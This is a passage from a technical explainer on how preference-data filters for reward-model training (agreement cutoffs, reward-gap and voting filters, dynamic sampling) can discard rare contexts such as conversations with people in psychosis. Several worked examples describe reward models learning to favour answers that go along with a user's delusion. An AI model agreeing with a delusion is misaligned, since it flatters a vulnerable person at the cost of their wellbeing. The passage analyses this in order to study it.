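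If critics never post ratings, the method fails. The formula always gives 2.5, because half of the people contribute nothing to the sum. A common variant, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of people, gives 5. The true average is still 3. If the critics had thought the film deserved four stars, the true average would be 4.5 but the site would have the same data, so no choice of weights could give the right average in both cases.

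For this reason, Schnabel and colleagues assume that every rating has some chance of appearing. Researchers who study learning from a running system's records use a similar condition called full support. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) defines it for two policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. The old policy, which produced the records, must have had some chance of choosing any action that the new policy might choose in the same situation. Without full support, the bias depends on the expected reward of the missing actions, and *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) points out that the records contain no information about that reward.

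Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) show in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that existing methods can fail catastrophically when the system that logged the data never takes some actions, which is common when there are many to choose from. They examine three remedies: restricting the actions the system may take, restricting the policies it may learn, and extrapolating the missing rewards from known ones. Extrapolation requires an assumption about how the unknown cases resemble the known ones, which the records alone cannot confirm.

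Reweighting preference data can compensate for a context's small chance of entering the training set, but not for its having no chance at all. Under random sampling, even a context that makes up 0.01% of use has some chance of being included, so a developer can give its few examples more weight, although the result will be noisy. NVIDIA's team removed non-English prompts from HelpSteer2, and no weighting of the remaining English examples could have restored the missing judgements.

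### From ratings to preference pairs

The same problems with counting and test scores occur in preference data. A filter can keep most of the examples but lose many of the contexts. If a developer removes rare contexts from both the training and the test data, the average test score can rise even if the assistant's answers in those contexts get worse.

Filtering preference data is in one respect more serious than pruning in recommender research, because it affects the examples that train the assistant itself. Beel and Brunel define pruning as removing data that a working recommender system would keep, so a film site may still learn from users whom researchers leave out of their experiments.

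The comparison does not hold for how much a model can do without direct examples. A pure collaborative filtering system represents films only as columns in a table, so it cannot connect two films about grief unless the same people have rated both. It also cannot personalise suggestions for a new user whose row is empty. Castells and Jannach contrast this with content-based systems, which use descriptions of the items. Such a system can recommend a film that nobody has rated because it resembles others the user liked.

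A language model is closer to a content-based system, but it shares far more knowledge across contexts than either kind of recommender. It has learned about psychosis from ordinary text before it is trained on any preference pairs. It also reads the user's message, and labels from related contexts can improve its answer. The 23% higher error for light MovieLens users therefore doesn't show how much worse an assistant will be in a rare context. The loss could be much smaller, but shared learning can also spread bad behavior. For example, pairs that reward agreement in everyday conversations could make a model more likely to agree with a delusion.

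## Cutoffs on annotator agreement

A minimum-sample threshold depends on how many examples a context has, while an agreement cutoff removes individual examples whose annotators disagree too much. A context with plenty of examples can therefore still lose most of them if people disagree about what a good answer in that context looks like.

### HelpSteer3's rule step by step

Wang and colleagues published an unusually exact rule for HelpSteer3-Preference. Once three to five annotators had scored a pair of answers from −3 to +3, with no zero and with negative scores favouring the first answer, the team processed the sample in four steps:

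1. It removed the sample if even one annotator had marked neither answer as valid.
2. It kept the three scores closest to one another and discarded any others.
3. It removed the sample if those three scores were more than two points apart.
4. It averaged the three scores, rounded to the nearest whole number and left samples at zero out of reward-model training.

| Scores | Three closest | Spread | Average | Result |
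|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −2, +2, +2, +3 | +2, +2, +3 | 1 | 2.33 | kept, with a label of +2 |
| −3, +1, +3 | −3, +1, +3 | 6 | not needed | removed |
| −1, +1, +1 | −1, +1, +1 | 2 | 0.33 | released as a tie, not trained on |

Suppose the first answer gently questions a frightened person's belief that the neighbours are listening, and the second goes along with it. From the scores in the top row, a reward model learns that going along is better, exactly as if all five annotators had chosen +2. The label doesn't show that two of the five preferred the first answer, one of them strongly. The reward model learns nothing about this prompt from the scores in the middle row or the bottom row, although two of the three annotators in the bottom row slightly preferred the second answer.

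The team screened prompts for safety before applying the agreement cutoff, so some gaps on sensitive subjects may be due to the screening rather than the cutoff.

Three scores on the same side of zero can never be more than two points apart, so step 3 only removes samples whose three closest scores fall on both sides of zero. Samples with mixed scores pass step 3 only if every score is −1 or +1, and the average of those scores always rounds to zero. Every pair used to train the reward model therefore has three scores that favour the same answer, and the training data contain no disagreement about which answer is better.

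Under this rule, extra annotators make a disagreement more likely to end up as a firm label, when they ought to make it easier to see. If the population is evenly split on a question and everybody feels strongly, a sample with three annotators survives step 3 only if all three agree, which has a 25% chance. With four annotators, it survives unless they split two against two, so the chance is 62.5%. Step 3 can never remove a sample with five annotators, because at least three of the five scores must be on the same side. The evenly split question therefore always gets a label, and chance decides which answer that label favours.

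Step 1, by contrast, removes more samples when there are more annotators. If each annotator has a 5% chance of marking neither answer as valid, it removes 14% of samples with three annotators and 23% of those with five. It is also the step most likely to remove prompts that current models answer badly.

### How much the cutoffs remove

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* how much data they lost by applying a very similar rule to comparisons of answers from the earlier HelpSteer2 dataset. The limit on spread removed 10% of the tasks. Of the remainder, 22% had an average preference of zero, and the team excluded those too because such weak preferences might add noise. That left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original tasks. Excluding mild disagreements removed about twice as many samples as excluding wide ones, though a reward model probably learns less from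 a pair of answers that people find nearly equal.

Losses can be larger. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators first wrote criteria for comparing two outputs, such as whether a poem describes a picture vividly, and three of them then judged each pair by those criteria. The team removed 38% of the samples, 23% because the criteria were too vague or too specific and 15% because the annotators reached no consensus. The final benchmark has 3,725 pairs.

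These pairs are for testing, so the exclusions remove nothing from a model's training data. But they allow a reward model to score well on the benchmark without being tested on any pair on which the three annotators, all doctoral students in computer science, could not agree. The vagueness rule may matter as much as the disagreement rule, since it is hard to write precise criteria for a kind of conversation that nobody has studied much.

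### What annotators disagree about

These losses would be mostly harmless if disagreement were just carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked whether it is by examining the individual votes behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, including pairs its creators had left out for high disagreement. A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed on which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

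Three of the researchers then went through 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded the causes. One pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
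| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from differences in people's preferences rather than mistakes. Their coding was somewhat subjective, with only moderate agreement between them, and 50 pairs per dataset is a small sample.

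Developers can drop much of this disagreement, such as disagreement about headings, without losing much. Losing disagreement about refusals is more serious, because whether and how to refuse a request matters most in sensitive conversations. The zeros for HelpSteer2 probably reflect its choice of prompts, since some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection about harmful requests. The same cutoff could therefore remove disagreements about style from one dataset and disagreements about safety from another.

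### Agreement statistics before and after filtering

Dataset papers usually report agreement as a kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The HelpSteer papers use a weighted version that penalizes disagreements by the square of the distance between the two scores, so a disagreement between −3 and +3 counts far more than one between −1 and +1.

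| Data | Statistic | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | weighted kappa | 0.489 | 0.843, or 0.878 without ties |
| HelpSteer2, from separate ratings | weighted kappa | 0.389 | not given |
| MultiPref | weighted kappa | 0.268 | not given |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | weighted kappa | not given | 0.890 |

The rise from 0.489 to 0.843 is weak evidence of label quality, because the filter selects for agreement. Suppose three annotators ignore the answers and each pick one of the six scores at random. Their weighted kappa would be zero. HelpSteer3's rule would keep 60 of the 216 possible combinations, and the kappa among those is 0.83. (It is 0.76 if the gap between −1 and +1 counts as one step instead of two.) After filtering, random guessing can therefore produce nearly the same kappa as the real annotators did. The kappa of 0.489 before filtering is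 what shows that NVIDIA's annotators were not guessing.

Figures from different papers are also hard to compare. The HelpSteer2 rows differ partly because annotators compared two answers directly in one case, while Zhang and colleagues subtracted separate ratings in the other. Jin and colleagues report 0.701 on another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and do not say whether they calculated it before or after removing the disputed samples.

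Kappa can be low when people mostly agree. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 70% of Indonesian items, yet kappa was only 0.093. Nearly 80% of items received a "yes" from most annotators, so chance agreement was about 67%. A context in which annotators nearly always prefer one kind of answer could look unreliable for the same reason, and a developer who ranked contexts by kappa might drop it by mistake.

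### The case for cutoffs

Some labels are wrong. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the human labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with the choices of eight highly ranked reward models. None of the eight models agreed with 7.1% of the labels, and only one to three agreed with another 18.7%. Together, these labels make up more than a quarter of the dataset.

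Reward models can be wrong too, so the team took 160 examples from across the range and had three new annotators judge each one. In the group with no support from the committee, the new annotators often rejected the original label as well, and 64% of those cases were plain mistakes. In one, a user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the original annotator preferred the answer that suggested board games again. Judged by GPT-4, an assistant trained on a cleaned version of the dataset won or tied 77% of comparisons against one trained on the original.

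These results support removing bad labels more strongly than they support an agreement cutoff. When the three new annotators disagreed with one another, mislabelling explained only 2% of cases, while subjective requests, different criteria and different standards explained 94%. In this small sample, a label that contradicted every reward model was a much better sign of error than disagreement between annotators, which favours filtering by reward-model votes instead. HelpSteer3 also keeps the three closest scores, which removes many lone mistakes before the limit on spread applies.

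Yeh and colleagues also found that low or no agreement with the committee affected 39% of the labels in the harmlessness part of the dataset, against 21% in the helpfulness part. Yet the new annotators agreed with one another more in the harmlessness part, perhaps because they so often agreed that both answers were bad. HelpSteer3's first step would remove those samples. That is reasonable for a method that needs a preferred answer, but the judgement that both answers are harmful is useful, and a preference pair cannot record it.

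Another argument for filtering is that some votes do not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no settled opinion on, then gave different answers months later. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts are not necessarily better, but the result shows that a minority of unreliable annotators can decide many labels.

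Unlike an agreement cutoff, this kind of filter checks annotators against themselves, for example by asking the same question twice, so it can keep a person who consistently disagrees with everyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues object to dropping high-disagreement items because doing so excludes genuinely complex cases.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how annotator agreement in the training data affects reward models, using summaries of online posts. They trained four models on 2,000 comparisons each: one on the comparisons with the highest agreement, one on those with the lowest, one on a random sample, and one on a selection that matched the range of agreement in the full data. The lowest-agreement set produced by far the least accurate model, and the selection that matched the full range produced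 the most accurate.

This is probably because people agree most readily when one answer is obviously worse. A model trained only on such pairs learns to detect obvious faults. The highest-agreement model's scores tracked expert ratings of factual consistency better than the full-range model's did (a rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.35), but tracked ratings of relevance (0.51 against 0.74) and coherence (0.35 against 0.54) less well. The test comparisons were a random sample and so included contested pairs, which gave a mixed training set some advantage. The experiment covers one task and small datasets, but its results favour a loose cutoff over both a strict one and a training set of contested pairs.

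### Is disagreement more common in rare contexts?

Agreement cutoffs will reduce a rare context's share of the data only if annotators disagree about it more than about other contexts. This is plausible, since written guidelines tend to cover common cases and few annotators have experience of unusual ones. But no published study appears to have compared disagreement on preference pairs from rare and common contexts. Evidence on how disagreement varies by topic and language is mixed.

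Agreement varies by topic. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators marked evaluative language in texts from various fields. They reached moderate agreement on technology, fair agreement on medicine and none on psychology. Because this was a linguistic labelling task, it does not show that people would disagree about answers to psychological questions, although clinicians do not always agree on how to answer a person in crisis. It also does not show that rare situations produce more disagreement, since psychology texts are not rare.

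The evidence on languages does not support a simple link between rarity and annotator agreement. *POLAR* (2025), a dataset of polarised online posts in many languages, has moderate agreement for most of them and good agreement for a few, including Khmer and Telugu, which are not among the most common languages online. In HelpSteer3-Preference, weighted kappa is 0.857 for the multilingual part and about 0.895 for the rest. But these figures were calculated after filtering, and the multilingual annotators came from a different company and gave more hedged scores.

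For the rarest languages, there may be no annotator agreement to measure. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. Papers were most likely to leave out agreement figures for the language with the fewest resources, often because researchers wanted to spare annotators repeated exposure to abuse. The audit found no native-language material on self-harm in Hausa or Swahili, so there were no judgements to compare.

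*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a dataset before and after an agreement filter. Two experts judged who was responsible or to blame in short scenarios, and the researchers removed the 1,161 of 8,800 questions on which the experts disagreed. The broad mix of scenarios stayed similar, but the frequencies of the verdicts changed. This suggests that agreement filters don't always distort a dataset's subject matter. However, the researchers compared only broad categories, which could hide the loss of a rare context. A context that made up 0.1% of the questions would have had only about nine before filtering.

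Researchers could test the premise by sorting the pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 into contexts and applying a cutoff, since Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes for both datasets. A context that makes up 0.1% of HelpSteer2 would have only about 12 pairs, too few for a separate estimate. But pooling all the contexts below 0.1% would show whether the cutoff removes a larger share of their pairs than of pairs from common contexts.

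A cutoff can also leave a rare context with too few examples even when annotators disagree about it no more often than about common ones. HelpSteer2-Preference kept about 70% of its tasks. If a context started with ten expected examples and lost the same 30% as everything else, its share of the data would not change, but its chance of reaching a minimum of ten would fall from 54% to 17%. If a shortage of specialists means a rare context gets three annotators per sample while a common one gets five, HelpSteer3's rule will remove a larger share of the rare context's samples, even if people disagree about both equally often.

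### Keeping every vote

Developers can also keep contested pairs and train on all the votes. Suppose three annotators prefer answer A and two prefer B. If the developer reduces the votes to a majority label, training pushes the predicted probability that A wins towards 1. If the developer keeps all five votes, the average error is smallest at a probability of 0.6, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(3/2), or about 0.41. If a cutoff removes the pair, the score difference between A and B depends entirely on other pairs.

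In practice, keeping all the votes is not enough for an ordinary reward model to identify contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained such models on majority labels and on all the votes, then tested whether the difference between the scores of a pair's two responses predicted disagreement. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels reached 0.458 and the one trained on all the votes 0.438, so a small score difference was no sign that people disagreed.

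A model that predicted ratings on HelpSteer2 scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when they were sharply split. Language models that act as judges were also decisive when annotators disagreed. On MultiPref, one picked a winner in 73% of agreed pairs and 76% of sharply contested ones. When one assistant complied with a disputed request and another refused, it chose the one that complied 68% of the time and the one that refused 18% of the time.

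A single score cannot distinguish two answers that everybody finds equally good from two that each have passionate supporters, because in both cases the right difference is about zero. A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead. In the main version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the scores for an answer follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the difference between two answers is also normal:

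r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

Here ρ is the correlation between people's judgements of the two answers. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts the model so that its predicted shares of these labels match the annotators' votes as closely as possible.

Suppose the mean difference is 1 in favour of A. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of people prefer A, 16% see a tie and almost nobody prefers B. If the standard deviation is 3, the model predicts 57% for A and 31% for B. An ordinary reward model would give the same result in both cases.

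The normal-distribution version raised the AUROC on MultiPref from 0.458 to 0.615. Another version predicts the share of annotators who will give each rating from 1 to 5, and it reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, against 0.489 for the best ordinary model. The normal-distribution version predicted which answer people preferred as accurately as ordinary models did, and the ratings version was slightly less accurate. At an AUROC of 0.648, the model still gets about one comparison in three wrong, so it gives only a rough warning of disagreement and does not replace asking more people.

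A normal distribution has a single peak, so it fits poorly when half the annotators love an answer and half hate it. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) allow several peaks by using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Their model refines random noise step by step into a score, and repeating this many times gives a set of scores. When they compared these scores with repeated human annotations, the peaks became more distinct as disagreement grew. Using the model as the reward also improved the assistant they trained.

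Some evidence suggests that keeping ratings that disagree improves a model's behaviour as well as its predictions. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on majority votes. But each answer had about three ratings, so the model trained on all of them also had about three times as many judgements, which may explain part of the gain. Raters differed at least slightly on 85% of the answers, so a rule requiring full agreement would have kept only about 260 of the 1,761 answers.

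Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use their models to find contested examples and then remove them or handle them separately, but predicting disagreement does not settle what an assistant should say when people are split. For benchmarks, the researchers favour removal, because a judge that always picks a winner penalises assistants that refuse or ask for clarification when that is reasonable. Of the 50 most divisive prompts they found in one benchmark, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge chose the compliant answer every time. Removing such prompts makes the scores fairer, but the benchmark then no longer tests how assistants handle them.

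All these methods need the individual votes. The public versions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally contained only combined labels. Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreements because the datasets' creators had kept the votes and agreed to release them.

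## Filters based on model confidence

A confidence filter can work with a single human label per pair, because it compares that label with a model's judgement of the same two answers, whereas an agreement cutoff needs several annotators for every pair. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, estimate that having OpenAI's GPT-4o check the roughly 160,000 training pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset costs about $350. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human judgement, one extra human label for each pair would cost at least $160,000.

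The model that does the checking has usually learned mostly from common contexts, yet its scores also determine which labels from rare contexts remain.

### How the filters work

Several of these filters use the reward gap, the difference between a reward model's scores for the two answers in a pair:

reward gap = r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer)

The gap is the model's score for the chosen answer, which is the one the label marks as better, minus its score for the other answer. If the gap is negative, the model scores the other answer higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2 means that the model gives the chosen answer an 88% probability of being preferred, and a gap of −2 means 12%.

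The reward-gap filter has three steps:

1. Train several reward models on the dataset. Yeh and Li trained eight with different random seeds.
2. Calculate the gap for each pair and average it over the models.
3. Drop the p% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

Because p is fixed in advance, this filter removes the same share of a dataset with perfect labels as of one full of mistakes.

Voting filters do not remove a fixed share of pairs. Yeh and Li scored each pair with six public reward models, and a model votes against the label if it gives the rejected answer the higher score. The majority rule removes a pair if at least four models vote against its label, and the unanimous rule removes it only if all six do. In another version, a single language model, GPT-4o, scores both answers, and the filter removes the pair if the rejected answer scores higher.

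*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines two reward models, one trained only on human-verified labels and the other on labels from language models that were given similar human-labelled examples. One rule keeps a pair from the unverified pool only if the first reward model agrees with its label and either the second reward model or a group of language models does too. About five million pairs met this rule.

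In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) filtered out both doubtful and easy examples. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 judge 20,000 labelled examples and dropped those on which its verdict differed from the label, which left 13,772. A much smaller model then judged each remaining example five times, and they dropped those it got right every time, which left 3,949. This second step has a 59% chance of dropping an example if the small model has a 90% chance of judging it correctly, but only a 3% chance if the model has a 50% chance.

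### Correct labels dropped and wrong labels kept

A confidence filter can drop a correct label because the model assigns it low confidence, or keep a wrong label because the model assigns it high confidence. The table shows both errors with seven invented pairs, five from common contexts and two from conversations with people in psychosis. The filter drops the two pairs with the smallest gaps.

| Subject | Chosen answer | Label | Reward gap | Result |
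|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone bill | explains the charge | correct | 2.1 | kept |
| Refund request | includes the order number | correct | 1.4 | kept |
| Recipe | converts the units properly | correct | 0.9 | kept |
| Train journey | allows time to change trains | correct | 0.3 | kept |
| Spreadsheet | gives a formula that fails | wrong | −1.2 | dropped |
| Neighbours listening | gently questions the belief | correct | −0.8 | dropped |
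| Messages hidden in the news | goes along with the belief | wrong | 1.6 | kept |

The example assumes that the reward model learned from everyday conversations that people like agreement. Filtering raises the overall share of correct labels from five in seven (71%) to four in five (80%). But of the two pairs about psychosis, it removes the correctly labeled one and leaves the wrongly labeled one.

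Some developers reverse doubtful labels instead of dropping them. Here, that would correct the spreadsheet label but make the label on the pair about the neighbours wrong. Five of the seven labels would still be correct, but both labels about psychosis would be wrong. A milder filter that drops only the pair with the smallest gap would do better, because it would remove the spreadsheet mistake and keep both psychosis pairs.

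The wrong label that the filter keeps also agrees with what the reward model had already learned, so training on it strengthens the existing error. The filter has removed the pair that could have corrected that error.

### When voting helps and when it hurts

Using several models makes random errors less likely to decide the outcome. But it can make things worse in a context where most of the models share the same mistake. Suppose that 75% of the labels are correct, and that six models vote independently under the majority rule. The result depends on how often each model prefers the worse answer:

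| | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 40% of the time | Wrong 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels removed | 0.1% | 18% | 54% |
| Wrong labels removed | 98% | 54% | 18% |
| Share of remaining labels that are correct | 99.5% | 84% | 62% |

A vote can improve the labels in a rare context as long as the models are right more than 50% of the time there, even if they are much less accurate than elsewhere. If they are usually wrong, the vote removes mainly correct labels.

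Real votes are not independent. Three of the six models on Yeh and Li's committee share the base model Gemma-2-27B. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on a popular benchmark for reward models descend from the same model or were trained on very similar data. Six identical models would be no better than one, so at an error rate of 10% they would remove 10% of the correct labels, instead of the 0.1% that six independent models would remove.

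The reward-gap filter is even less independent, since its eight models all learn from the dataset they are checking. Different random seeds give them no new information about a rare context. Such a filter may not remove rare pairs more often, though, because a model that trains on the same pair many times may memorise the label, and the gap will then be positive whether the label is right or wrong.

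The same problem affects estimates of how many labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* uses the share of examples flagged by Cleanlab as its estimate. Cleanlab is a program that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions, so it can count correct labels as noise when the model gives them a low probability.

Filtering works considerably better with labels from outside the loop. The Skywork developers compared filtering with and without human-verified labels on an early version of their data. After eight rounds, reward models trained on the unfiltered data averaged 72.2 on a set of benchmarks. Filtering with models alone raised this to 74.2, and adding human labels raised it to 79.0.

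A few clean labels can also show where errors are concentrated. *CleanRM* (2026) models noise separately for each example and uses a small set of clean feedback to deal with it. If an example's label has a chance ρ of being wrong, its expected training error is:

(1 − ρ) × error with the true label + ρ × error with the reversed label

Once ρ exceeds one half, training pushes the model mainly towards the wrong answer. This is a reason to filter in a rare context where annotators are usually wrong, but the developer needs some trustworthy labels from that context to know that the annotators are usually wrong there.

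### PrefCleanBench

The best evidence that confidence filters work comes from PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li's comparison of 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. The datasets range from 8,677 training pairs in HelpSteer2 to 160,800 in HH-RLHF. For each method and dataset, Yeh and Li trained Meta's Llama 3 8B with DPO on the cleaned data and compared it with one trained on the original data. They scored the answers with a reward model that had not been used in the cleaning.

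The table gives average scores for six of the methods. The scale has no natural unit, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, reverse the label | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
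| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Keep 6,000 prompts on varied subjects | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removal by majority vote was the only method that raised the average on all four datasets. Ten of the 13 methods lowered it on UltraFeedback. The method in the last row does not check labels, but it did better than no cleaning on three datasets, on one of them using less than 4% of the prompts.

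Yeh and Li also tried majority-vote removal with eight other training methods, including DPO, and it raised the average in 30 of 32 combinations of method and dataset. The larger of the two exceptions was a fall from 6.92 to 4.31 on HelpSteer2. With five base models, it raised the average every time on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only five times out of ten on the other two datasets.

The result for the unanimous vote is puzzling. A majority vote would also remove every pair that a unanimous vote removes, and these are the pairs whose labels look most clearly wrong. Yet removing only these pairs nearly halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the majority vote, which removes them along with others, raised it by a third. Yeh and Li found that the score also fell with two other scoring models, but they do not report repeated training runs, so chance differences between runs may explain part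 of the pattern.

The results also depend on the scoring model. On UltraFeedback, one of the two alternative scoring models rated every cleaning method, including the majority vote, below no cleaning. Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare answers to 200 test prompts, and report how often the model trained on cleaned data won or tied. Two equally good models would score above 50% on this measure, because ties count as successes. On UltraFeedback, the reward-gap filter reached 68% even though it lowered the average reward.

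Yeh and Li also varied the strength of the reward-gap filter. On UltraFeedback, the average fell steadily from 3.99 with 10% of pairs removed to 3.73 with 40% removed. On HH-RLHF, it was highest with 30% removed. The best strength therefore depends on the dataset, and it could plausibly depend on the context within a dataset.

None of these results are broken down by context. PKU-SafeRLHF consists of harmful requests in 19 categories, so the large gain there shows that filtering can help with a sensitive subject. But its 73,000 training pairs give a model many more examples to learn from than a rare context would.

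The benchmark also can't measure how many correct labels a method removes, because nobody knows the true labels. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had voted against. Some had correct labels, and many had poor prompts, such as greetings, vague questions or requests for a list of products without any information about them. Removing a vague prompt is usually sensible, but a person in crisis may also write vaguely.

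### Human checks and losses by source

The Skywork developers had people judge a random sample of the pairs that their two reward models had sorted. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and with 92% of its reversals. This suggests that the filter kept some wrong labels and reversed some correct ones, although some of the disagreements may reflect taste instead of error.

Agreement depended heavily on which models were used for filtering. With two older public reward models, it fell to 71% for kept labels and 60% for reversed ones, so about four in ten reversals were mistakes. Yeh and Li's committee also included a version of one of these models. The two projects used different data, but the comparison suggests that a filter can improve average results while removing many correct labels.

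The developers did not split the check by context. Measuring the error rate in a rare one would require deliberately sampling more of it.

Before this automatic stage, the developers actively looked for their reward model's weak spots. They tested it on human-verified pairs and searched the unverified pool for similar ones to label. For each verified pair, the number of similar pairs they looked for was:

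k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5; otherwise k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the verified choice. The search produced eight new pairs from a pair that the model got wrong, and one from a pair that it got right with 90% confidence. This counters the usual tendency of confidence filters to favour examples that a model already handles well. But the search starts from verified pairs, so it is unlikely to reach a context that has none.

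Anugraha and colleagues published the share of examples from each source after each step of the R3 filter. Multiplying these rounded shares by the totals gives approximate retention rates:

| Source | Kept by the first step | Kept by both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Step-DPO (mathematics) | 96% | 25% |
| AceCodePair (programming) | 92% | 37% |
| Skywork preferences | 76% | 10% |
| Tulu 3 (general instructions) | 73% | 14% |
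| Preference Collection | 48% | 6% |
| Feedback Collection | 48% | 18% |
| UltraFeedback (general conversation) | 41% | 24% |

The filter that removes doubtful labels kept almost all of the mathematics examples and less than half of the general conversation. Part of the reason is label format. UltraFeedback and the Feedback Collection use scores from 1 to 5, which DeepSeek-R1 had to match exactly, while most other sources only require choosing the better of two answers. Across the whole dataset, the first step kept about 41% of examples with five-point scores and 80% of comparisons. Label format does not explain the loss from the Preference Collection, which appears to consist of comparisons. Subjective criteria could be another reason, but the published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

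The second step changed the mix of sources again, keeping more than half of the remaining UltraFeedback examples but only about an eighth of those from the Preference Collection. One model trained on the final 3,949 examples performed better on some benchmarks than versions trained on all 13,772. Those benchmarks mostly cover chat, mathematics, programming and safety, with no separate results for rare situations.

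Disagreement between models can also be a reason to keep an example. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran four models on questions about images and kept only those on which the models disagreed. They then wrote a checklist for each question and formed pairs from answers whose checklist scores were far enough apart. Training on these pairs raised the average on three tests from 81.1 to 82.7, while training on pairs chosen only by the correctness of the final answer lowered it to 75.8. The method favours hard prompts but requires a clear gap between the two answers, which could exclude questions where a good answer differs only subtly from a bad one.

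### Skipping prompts on which every attempt gets the same score

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can filter prompts by the assistant's success rate instead of a reward model's confidence. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this dynamic sampling. The assistant answers each prompt 16 times, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the recipe discards the prompt and draws another, until it has a full batch of 512 prompts with mixed results.

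The discarded prompts would have had no effect anyway. The underlying algorithm, GRPO, rates each answer by its difference from the group's average score:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

When all the scores are the same, every difference is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the chance of this happening. If the model solves a prompt with probability p and makes G independent attempts:

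chance of identical scores = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | Skipped with 8 attempts | Skipped with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |

Bay and Yearick calculate that, in a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight attempts would have identical scores. Without dynamic sampling, a batch of 512 such prompts would contain about 287 useful ones.

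A rare programming language in which the model's code nearly always fails would therefore supply almost no training signal. The failed groups would be equally useless without dynamic sampling. Dynamic sampling fills the batch with more prompts that the model sometimes solves, so the model improves faster on those while its performance on the rare language stays the same.

The recipe's developers found that adding dynamic sampling raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no gain in accuracy. But unlike the original rule, the one it describes can remove individual correct answers, so the two results may be for different methods.

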